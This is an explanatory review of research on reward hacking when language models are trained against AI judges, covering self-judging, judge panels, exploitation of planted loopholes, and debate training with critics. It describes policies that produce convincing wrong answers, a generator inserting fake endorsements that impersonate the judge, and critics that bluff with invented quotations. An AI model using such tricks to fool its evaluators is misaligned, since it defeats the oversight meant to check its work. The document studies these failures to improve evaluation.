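Developers often have no answer key for the tasks they want to train on, so some let a model grade its own answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this practice against a hidden answer key. Training raised the judge's approval from 72% to 94%, while correctness stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept correctness low by preventing the policy from reasoning, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary training. The experiment is more useful for showing when such gaps appear and which safeguards fail.

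### A model trained on its own verdicts

The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The main policy was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the same model served as the judge. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The judge read the question, the final answer and the working, but no reference answer. It gave a score from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as acceptance.
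3. If the judge had accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two became a training pair.
4. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model, made the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

After two rounds, Zhou tested the policy on 1,319 new questions. A program compared each final answer with a reference answer that neither the policy nor the judge had access to. Averaged over three runs, the judge's approval rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Runs of five rounds gave similar results on a smaller set of questions.

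The approval gap was already 51 points before training, because the untrained judge accepted 65% of wrong answers. Training added about 23 points, bringing the gap to 74. In the run for which Zhou reports both rates, the false positive rate rose from 65.1% to 90.6%, while the true positive rate stayed at about 96%. Out of every 100 answers, the judge therefore accepted about 51 wrong ones before training and 72 afterwards.

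One model played both roles, so training could have made the judge more lenient instead of making the answers more convincing. Zhou checked this by having the original judge score the answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, the judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. With larger models in both roles, it rose from 44% to 93% at 8 billion parameters and from 60% to 89% at 14 billion. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so training cannot have raised the rate by fixing the obvious mistakes and leaving the subtle ones. The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average and tidy in form, but had arithmetic mistakes.

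Zhou also ran the training with an oracle reward taken from the answer key. The approval gap moved by less than 1 point and correctness rose by about 3 points. In the matching run with the judge's reward, approval rose by 14 points and correctness stayed flat. This is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the rise in approval. It is weaker evidence that the judge's reward kept correctness flat, because the policy, which got four in five questions wrong, gained only about 3 points even with the oracle reward. A policy that isn't allowed to reason probably can't learn much arithmetic under any reward.

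### Panels of judges

If the policy had learned only the quirks of one judge, a different judge should catch its errors. Zhou had models from other families and of other sizes score the same answers, without further training. The table shows one of the three runs.

| Judge | False positive rate | TPR minus FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 36 → 10 points |
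| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 points |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 points |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did. After training, it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and 65% on average over the three runs. It also accepted only about 64% of the right ones.

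Overlap between the judges' errors explains only part of the panel's failure. The three judges already shared many errors before training, when they unanimously accepted 44% of wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, they would have accepted 24%, the product of their separate rates. After training, the panel accepted 55%, and it would have accepted 47% even with independent errors, because training had made each judge more lenient.

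Zhou proves that a different rule for combining the judges' votes would not help, provided that the judges all respond to one shared signal of how plausible an answer looks. Under that assumption, any rule in which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, such as unanimity or a majority, must accept the answers that every judge finds plausible. The judges' verdicts on wrong answers were moderately correlated (0.29 to 0.38), which suggests that the assumption is only partly true, because the judges share a signal but also respond to other things.

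Using the panel as the training reward made matters worse. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and correctness did not improve. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. A policy trained to satisfy several judges at once seems to learn errors that fool judges in general.

### Why the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers

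Write $c$ for correctness. Subtracting it from the approval identity gives

$$\text{approval gap} = (1 - c) \times \text{FPR} - c \times (1 - \text{TPR})$$

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so that FPR and TPR both equal 1. Therefore

$$\text{approval gap} \le 1 - c$$

A policy that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, and one that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 10. Zhou compared this ceiling, using correctness from before training, with the gap after training:

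| Setting | Correctness before | Ceiling | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

When the gap and accuracy are measured on the same answers, the bound only restates that approval cannot exceed 100%, so it can't be falsified, although Zhou says it can. The version in the table can be tested because it uses accuracy before training to limit the gap afterward. It can fail if training makes the policy less accurate. In one pairing Wang tested, the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% by step 150, while its judge came to accept practically every answer. The gap reached about 98 points, exceeding the 67-point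 limit set by the starting accuracy.

The ceiling limits how many errors the judge can accept, but not how convincing each one is, so a low ceiling does little to protect someone who receives a wrong answer. When the policy was allowed to reason, its gap was under 9 points, yet the judge accepted 54% of its remaining wrong answers.

Low correctness also does not always lead to a large gap between approval and accuracy, because a strict judge can keep the false positive rate low. When Llama-3.1-8B served as both policy and judge, it initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B, and the gap grew less. Zhou therefore proposes computing a warning score before training by multiplying the initial false positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong. The score is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, and it ranked Zhou's settings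 by how badly they later did.

### How far the result generalizes

The large gaps on mathematics come from an artificial handicap. Zhou switched off the policy's reasoning mode and told it to return only a short structured answer. When the Qwen3 models could reason, they got 76–88% of such questions right, and their gaps after training were 9 to 13 points. The handicap is a reasonable way to study a policy at the limit of its ability, but nobody would train a mathematics model like this. The paper is also a preprint by a single author.

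Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, limiting only the length of its reasoning, and checked them with hidden tests. Choosing the judge's favorite of the 16 programs instead of a random one raised the approval rate from about 47% to 88%, but the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The effect can therefore occur without the artificial format, although this experiment used selection rather than training.

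The other experiment repeated the mathematics training with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, starting from about 24% correctness. In three of five runs, approval rose by 16 to 21 points with no detectable change in correctness. In the other two, neither approval nor the false positive rate rose. Chance differences between training runs can therefore determine whether the effect appears, even under conditions that favour it.

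### Judges that answer first

Zhou tried telling the judge to work out the answer itself and to reject when in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained Qwen3-4B policy's wrong answers. With the policy's answer still visible, Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and counted an acceptance only if they matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted in this 128-question test. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished its own gave almost the same rate on the full test set.

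Suppose that a judge reaches its own answer independently. It can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the policy, so it must itself be wrong on that question. If $s$ is the share of such questions that the judge solves,

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - s$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems on its own, so its false positive rate could be at most 7%. The actual rate was lower because two models that both get a problem wrong usually give different wrong answers. The rate would be closer to 7% if the judge and the policy tended to make the same mistakes.

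Zhou argues that the 71.9% rate, ten times the limit, shows that seeing the policy's answer had biased the judge toward it. That may be right, but a judge that ignored the instruction and never did the calculation would produce the same figure. The remedy may also work partly because it gave the judge more room to reason. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that answered first could use up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge had 256.

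The remedy also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The new reward stopped the policy from becoming more misleading, but the policy's correctness in mathematics stayed flat.

The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. A judge that gets a problem wrong will reject the right answer and accept a wrong one that agrees with its own mistake. On the programming problems, committing to its own approach before scoring made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The approval gap for programs picked from 16 rose from 59 to 64 points. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that answered first did no better than that.

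The mathematics experiment tested this remedy under unusually favorable conditions. With its reasoning suppressed, the policy got 20% of the questions right, while the judge, a copy of the same model, could get 93% right. People most want help from evaluators when the policy is stronger than the judge. The comparison also requires answers that either match or don't. Zhou leaves open how a judge could commit in advance when grading an essay, but suggests that it might write down its marking criteria first.

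### The judge's ability and the policy's

If a judge has to be able to solve the problem, its ability relative to the policy might decide how much hacking occurs. Wang set this idea against a simpler one, that only the judge's own ability matters. Wang's two small policies trained against judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, making 12 pairings in all. For each, Wang measured how far the false positive rate had moved from its starting value, $\text{FPR}_0$, toward 100%:

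$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

Wang measured each judge's ability before training by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC ended up with a lower $h$ (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). At the start of training, the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 16% of one policy's wrong answers and 22% of the other's. Late in training, it accepted about half. The other judges ended up accepting 76–99%. Size alone did not reliably predict $h$, which reached 0.37 for a Qwen judge, 0.67 for a Llama judge and 0.85 for an OLMo judge, although all three had 7 or 8 billion parameters and faced the same policy.

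One comparison that Wang planned in advance counts against the relative view. The smaller policy faced a judge 6.3 times its size, and the larger policy one 4.9 times its size. If the gap in ability determined how quickly a policy fooled its judge, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long as the larger one. Instead, it reached an $h$ of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. But with only two policies and 12 pairings, Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically.

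Only one judge in these runs was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the runs barely test a judge that is less capable than the policy. Google DeepMind's single-player baseline is closer to that case because it trains a policy against a frozen, weaker judge. Hacking sped up when the researchers weakened that judge further.

Wang's runs also show that accuracy measured during training can mislead developers, even when they have an answer key. Against the best judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on its training samples rose from 23% to 47%. But when Wang tested the policy on new problems partway through training, using only its most likely answer to each, there was no detectable improvement. Training had mainly made the policy's random samples resemble the answers it was already most likely to give.

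Training against a judge that has no reference answer can make a policy more accurate. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on harder mathematics problems against a judge with 26 billion parameters. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the answer key. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, which could be due to chance, so the judge's verdicts must have carried information about which answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign of reward hacking over 100 training steps.

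The setup was favourable because the policy was right most of the time and the judge was about 15 times its size. Training only on problems that the policy mostly failed improved it less, to 74.1% compared with 75.3% when training with the answer key, though that difference could be chance. The judge was also overconfident on those problems, giving the policy's answers an average 28% chance of being right when 17% were.

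Agnihotri and Kapoor credit *calibration*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 are right. But Wang also fitted each judge's scores to the true answers before training, and the policies still exploited those judges, so a judge's strength may matter more than its calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor both work for the company that built their judge, so an independent replication would be valuable.

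### Predicting which errors training finds

Even a good judge has several weaknesses, and a training run may exploit only one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed that a developer can often predict which, using a quantity they call *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, $p$ is how often it makes a given type of error before training, and FPR is how often the judge accepts errors of that type. Exposure is the number of rewards per step that the policy would receive for that type of error at the start of training.

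They studied 14 types of output that contain no real mathematical work but that some judges mark as correct. These outputs expose failures of the judge and would hardly persuade a person. The judges also had an easier task than in Zhou's experiment, because they saw the reference answer and only had to compare the output with it.

The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced only 19 such responses out of 174,760 by itself, and runs from an unaltered starting point showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce each type at a controlled rate. Exploitation then appeared in 12 of the main runs. The first type that the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six.

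They then planted just two types at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and recorded their predictions before training. In one run, the policy produced one type in 2.1% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The policy produced the other type in only 0.6% of its answers, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the exposures were 3.3 rewards per step for the first type and 1.4 for the second, and the policy exploited the first type first. The predictions were right in all six runs.

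Exposure predicts only which type of error comes first. In several runs, training made the first type so common that it no longer stood out, and then a type that the judge accepted more often took over.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The training algorithm, GRPO, explains why. It has the policy write a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If $q$ is the share of a group of eight that the judge accepts, each accepted answer receives a push of

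$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1 - q)}{8q}}$$

The judges accepted about 20% of answers on the hard problems, which works out to a push of about 1.9 toward each accepted answer. They accepted about 64% on the easy problems, for a push of 0.7. Low correctness therefore leaves room for a large approval gap and can also make each accepted error count for more in training.

The results complicate Wang's finding that better judges are harder to exploit. Lyu and colleagues measured the accuracy of two judges on the policy's ordinary answers. On hard problems, the judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one. Wang's policies fooled their judges with ordinary wrong solutions, so a test on ordinary solutions measured the relevant weakness. Such a test cannot measure how a judge handles outputs that rarely appear in it. Lyu and colleagues planted their errors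 and knew what to look for, so it is still unclear whether the method works on errors that a larger policy discovers.

### Training, selection and prompting

A developer can also optimize against a judge without training, by using best-of-N or by rewriting the prompt until scores improve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compared these two methods with training in theory and found no general ranking, so they are not necessarily safer, even if they change the policy less.

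Distance from the original policy is a poor guide to the approval gap. Suppose a policy produces three worthless outputs equally often, and the judge gives full marks to the second. One method shifts the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%. Another shifts them to 33%, 40% and 27%. By KL divergence, the second set is about twenty times closer to the original, but its approval gap can reach 40 points, compared with 33 for the first, because the second method makes the wrongly approved output more likely.

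Wahi then calculated what happens with five possible outputs, whose average true quality starts at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the judge overrates two outputs that are bad and rare, best-of-N raises true quality to 0.68, then lowers it to about 0.10 as N grows into the thousands. Under an idealized form of training, true quality peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. Under prompting, which Wahi modelled as a more restricted change, it ends at 0.60 because prompting cannot concentrate on the rare outputs. If the judge instead overrates a bad output that is already common, true quality under prompting falls to 0.04 while the judge's score reaches 0.87.

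These figures come from invented probabilities, not language models, so they only show what is possible. They are consistent with Lyu and colleagues' argument that the danger depends on how easily the policy can produce outputs that the judge misjudges. Wahi also cites a real case from their earlier work, in which an automatic process rewrote a system's prompt to suit a judge. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely.

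People can read a prompt and undo a bad change, although a one-line edit can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee. Developers often combine the methods, so their errors can compound. A new prompt can make a convincing mistake more common, selection can favour answers that contain it, and training on those answers can make it permanent.

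## Training a critic against the model that answers

If a judge sees only the case made by the model that answers, that model can learn to make mistakes the judge misses. Adding a critic during training rewards a second model for pointing out those mistakes. But the critic is also optimized against the judge, so it may learn to mislead the judge too.

### Advocates trained by self-play

In *self-play*, a model competes against copies of itself and learns from the results. Anthropic reported in a 2023 progress update that training debaters this way did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, obtained a small improvement. They used hidden QuALITY stories and verified quotations, much as Khan and colleagues had, and assigned each advocate an answer. Each advocate gave two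 speeches and could respond to the opponent only in the second.

The advocates were copies of Llama 3 8B that had first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of a speech, and Arnesen and colleagues continued the debate from both. They then used a variant of DPO to train the model to favour the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Without this tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although only half the consultants were right.

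Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶) on 433 questions, even though the debater's reward never used the correct answers.

A consultant trained by the same method also became more persuasive. The judge accepted its answer 36% of the time before training and about 50% afterwards, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. If accuracy stayed near its average of 68%, the judge's acceptance rate rose by about 14 points for both right answers (from 54% to 68%) and wrong ones (from 18% to 32%).

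Khan and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. The difference may be due to their judge. Arnesen and colleagues point out that it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which limited its accuracy to less than 60%.

### Both cases or a rebuttal?

Arnesen and colleagues also tested two formats between consultancy and debate. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge evaluated a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers averaged the two results. In *double consultancy*, the judge read both consultants' speeches together. The consultants did not see each other's arguments in either format.

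| Format | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate was 9 points better than single consultancy, and double consultancy, which has no rebuttals, was 7 points better. Averaging the two separate verdicts gave 4 of those 7 points, probably because one answer often had much better evidence and the judge's leniency or strictness cancelled out. Having the judge read both cases together added the other 3.

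Even the last 2 points may come from training rather than rebuttal, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. Debates with one speech per side, which left no chance to respond, were as accurate as debates with two. Either the debaters' rebuttals were poor or the judge did not use them.

Training with an opponent did change how the models argued. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before training, while the trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, a drop that was barely statistically significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the judge with an untuned GPT-4o, debaters that had persuaded the original judge also tended to persuade the new one (correlation 0.98). The correlation for consultants was 0.51, which suggests that they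 had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so training could not make the policy right more often. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the policy find its own answers. Their experiment at Google DeepMind used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Each training example went as follows:

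1. The *generator* reasoned privately about a problem and wrote a solution.
2. The *critic* read the problem and the solution, reasoned privately, and wrote a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.
4. The generator's reward, $r$, was the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward was $1 - r$.

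The game is *constant-sum*, because the two rewards always add up to 1. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Either player can also lose reward for breaking the format, and the critic can lose reward for exceeding its word limit.

One policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, learned both roles under different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training.

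Kenton and colleagues compared this setup with a single-player baseline, in which the judge saw only the solution, and with an oracle run, in which the reward was based on the correct answers. In the other runs, they used the correct answers only to measure results.

They tracked the judge's quality with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. An MCC of 1 means that every verdict is correct, and 0 means that the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In terms of correctness $c$ and approval $a$, it equals

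$$\text{MCC} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{a(1-a)}}$$

If a policy is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the answers' correctness is 0.53. If the policy misleads the judge into accepting 95% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.39. If a critic misleads the judge into accepting only 50% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, it falls to 0.30. MCC can therefore reveal exploitation by either the policy or the critic, which the approval rate alone would not.

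Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking, but MCC can also fall when the policy improves. If the judge in the example keeps its original acceptance rates while the share of correct answers rises to 90%, the MCC drops to 0.42 even though nobody has misled the judge. MCC is more convincing when reported alongside the accuracy of the policy's answers.

### Accuracy with and without the critic

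In the single-player baseline, accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's MCC also declined. Kenton and colleagues do not report the false positive rate separately, but these trends strongly suggest that it rose. If it had not, the reward could have kept rising as accuracy fell only if the judge had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the falling MCC suggests that it became worse.

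The generator learned crude tricks, such as adding comments in which it impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic approving its solution. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and the eighth is typed before lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The generator assumed that the ninth letter is always typed first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the ninth letter may have been typed before lunch or may arrive after some of the others have been typed in the afternoon. The generator's solution included made-up remarks from the critic and judge endorsing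 its logic, and the real judge repeated the mistaken argument and accepted the solution.

When the generator trained against a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of declining. The generator no longer impersonated other participants, but it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
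|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge and critic | 74.74% |
| Oracle reward | 77.30% |

Kenton and colleagues summarize this as recovering 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the difference between the baseline and the oracle run, and the critic closed part of it:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The 45% is a gain of only about two more right answers per 100. It is also a rough estimate, because there was only one oracle run, compared with three baseline runs and four with a critic. If the oracle's score were 75.85%, the lower end of its reported interval, the same gain would be about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that training with the critic reached a higher peak than the baseline. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

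The stability matters more in practice than the higher peak. A developer would need the correct answers to know when to stop the baseline at 72.63%, and could then use those answers as the reward. Without them, training may continue long after accuracy has started to fall. Accuracy plateaus in the critic runs, so the stopping point matters much less.

The generator may have hacked the judge less in the debate runs partly because it was learning more slowly. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in those runs to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. A baseline at the same reduced rate would help separate the effect of slower learning from the effect of debate.

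Some evidence suggests that the debate runs had settled. Kenton and colleagues matched generators and critics from different points in training against each other. Later generators won more often than earlier ones until about 40% of the way through training, and critics improved for roughly the first 25%. After those points, neither role improved consistently.

### Why tricks spread more easily than skills

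Kenton and colleagues also repeated the training on a random fifth of the problems. With the oracle reward, the policy did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but this difference was much smaller with the judge's reward. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning to solve the problems.

A plausible reason is that one trick can work on almost any problem. A fake endorsement may be just as effective in geometry as in algebra, whereas learning to solve a geometry problem may not help much with algebra. If so, the policy could learn a habit from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool and then use it everywhere.

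This may also explain why researchers disagree about whether the critic needs to be trained. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, training against a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic alongside the generator is essential. Arcadia Alignment had found no measurable benefit from optimizing the critic.

Both results can be right, because Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N, under which a policy cannot learn tricks that carry over between problems. During reinforcement learning, a generator can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss and exploit it repeatedly, so a critic that adapts may be more useful. But neither result settles the question, because Arcadia Alignment considers its result inconclusive and Google DeepMind's test of frozen critics was only preliminary.

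Two other remedies failed at Google DeepMind. In one, the judge had to choose the better of two solutions to the same problem. The generator hacked this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge often based its choice on something other than correctness. In the other, the generator had to present its work in short numbered steps, which should have made mistakes easier to find, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

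### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

A judge that can solve a problem does not need to rely on either player, so Kenton and colleagues tested a more dependent judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The single-player generator then hacked the judge faster. Adding a critic helped keep the judge's MCC stable and maintain accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the generator helped more with both.

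With the rebuttal, the weakened judge supported almost the same accuracy as the standard judge with only a critic. Its MCC was lower throughout but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start, though a poor judge slows learning.

The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge in preliminary runs. This agrees with the results of Arnesen and colleagues and of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A rebuttal may therefore help mainly when a judge cannot check the critic's claims for itself.

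The transcripts are less encouraging. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and this often fooled the judge. The generator's rebuttals used bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The extra round improved the judge's verdicts, but it also gave both players another chance to use persuasive tricks.

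### Critics that exploit the judge

Kenton and colleagues obtained their main results only after restricting the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward long arguments. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that accuracy collapsed during this kind of training.

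The collapse happens because a critic that wins nearly every time leaves right and wrong solutions both earning almost nothing, so the generator can no longer learn from the reward which to write. In the approval identity, the true positive rate falls toward the false positive rate. Approval also falls, so a developer who watches only for an unexpected rise in the generator's score would miss the problem.

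Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The critic has a built-in advantage because it writes after seeing the solution, while the generator must prepare for any possible attack. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented the critic from taking over, but it also restricts honest critics, which can need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake, especially to a weaker judge.

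The limits did not make the critic honest either. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Some critiques identified steps the generator had skipped, while others complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem. With a 150-word limit, the critic used more bold and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, although the generator's accuracy remained stable.

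One critic was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another was instructed to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Despite these different instructions, both ended up equally adversarial, because confirming a correct solution earned almost no reward.

The same effect can help the developer. Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. Training still raised its accuracy to about the usual peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. They call this a mild test because a model that has learned to deceive through training might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt. When they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, training did not correct its fabrications.

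### Convincing the judge of the truth

In ordinary debate training, the critic earns reward by opposing the generator, whether or not the solution is right. Kenton and colleagues also tested critics that had a reason to be truthful. They froze the generator and used the correct answers to train the critic. One version was rewarded for classifying each solution correctly, and the other for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, which meant defending right solutions and attacking wrong ones.

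The first version learned to classify solutions reasonably well, so the policy could identify many mistakes. The second version improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too random to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

This result bears on the hope that true arguments are easier to make convincing than false ones. The critic could learn to recognize the truth but had difficulty persuading a weaker judge of it, even when that was its only goal. With the standard judge, the critics in the main experiment still helped, but this difficulty may limit how far debate can improve accuracy. It could be one reason accuracy levelled off below the oracle run, though Kenton and colleagues did not establish the cause.

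### Why two similar experiments sound different

At about the same time, another team trained a proposer and a critic against a frozen judge, also on competition mathematics. The proposer's accuracy also rose, and with a weak judge it rose more with a critic than without one. But the team emphasized that the critic had learned to exploit the judge, which increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would first agree with a solution and then attack it harshly in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The illustrated runs came from a single random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

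A policy can keep improving while its judge becomes less reliable. Suppose a critic's attacks lower the acceptance rate from 90% to 40% for right solutions and from 40% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but a right solution still earns 0.3 more reward on average than a wrong one. Training therefore favours right solutions, though less strongly than before the attacks, when the difference was 0.5.

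Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the difficulty of the problems. Before training, the other team's policy could already solve most of its problems, and its judge was good at evaluating the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own policy still had a lot of room to improve at both solving problems and criticizing solutions.

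Problem difficulty also affects how much reward a critic can earn honestly. A critic that persuaded the judge only of real errors would earn an average of at most $1 - c$, where $c$ is the fraction of problems the generator answers correctly. That is 0.30 when the generator is right 70% of the time and 0.05 when it is right 95% of the time. As the generator improves, the critic must rely more on spurious attacks to keep earning reward. Harder problems can delay this, but if training succeeds, the generator will eventually improve on those too and the critic will face the same pressure.

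The teams also disagreed about the critic's purpose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who must argue the case regardless of guilt, so they accept a lying critic if the generator's answers improve. On that view, false critiques are a defect only when they weaken the reward. But if the debate itself is used to check answers, a critic that persuades the judge to reject right answers is a failure even if the generator improves.

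The stable MCC was measured with a judge who had read a critique, but the critic is discarded after training, so a user would see only the solution. With higher accuracy, users would receive fewer wrong answers, at least on problems like these. The results don't show whether an unaided reader would find the remaining wrong answers easier or harder to reject, and training the model to withstand a critic's attacks could make them harder. Testing this would require showing people, or a judge without the critic, solutions from before and after training and comparing the false positive rates.

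## Plans rated on paper and again after execution

Unlike a mathematics problem, a research proposal has no correct answer to compare against, so the only thorough check is to carry it out, which can take months. No study described here trains a policy on ratings of its plans and then carries out those plans. The nearest evidence comes from studies that did only one of these steps, and from one that optimized the workflow around a policy instead of the policy itself.

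### Research ideas before and after execution

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from a language model with ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, so that they would be cheap to test later. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came from. A language model had first rewritten every proposal in the same style, and in a small test experts did no better than chance at telling the two sources apart.

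Reviewers rated the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers' overall ratings correlated strongly with their ratings of excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). A policy trained to raise the overall rating would therefore have gained little by making its proposals more feasible.

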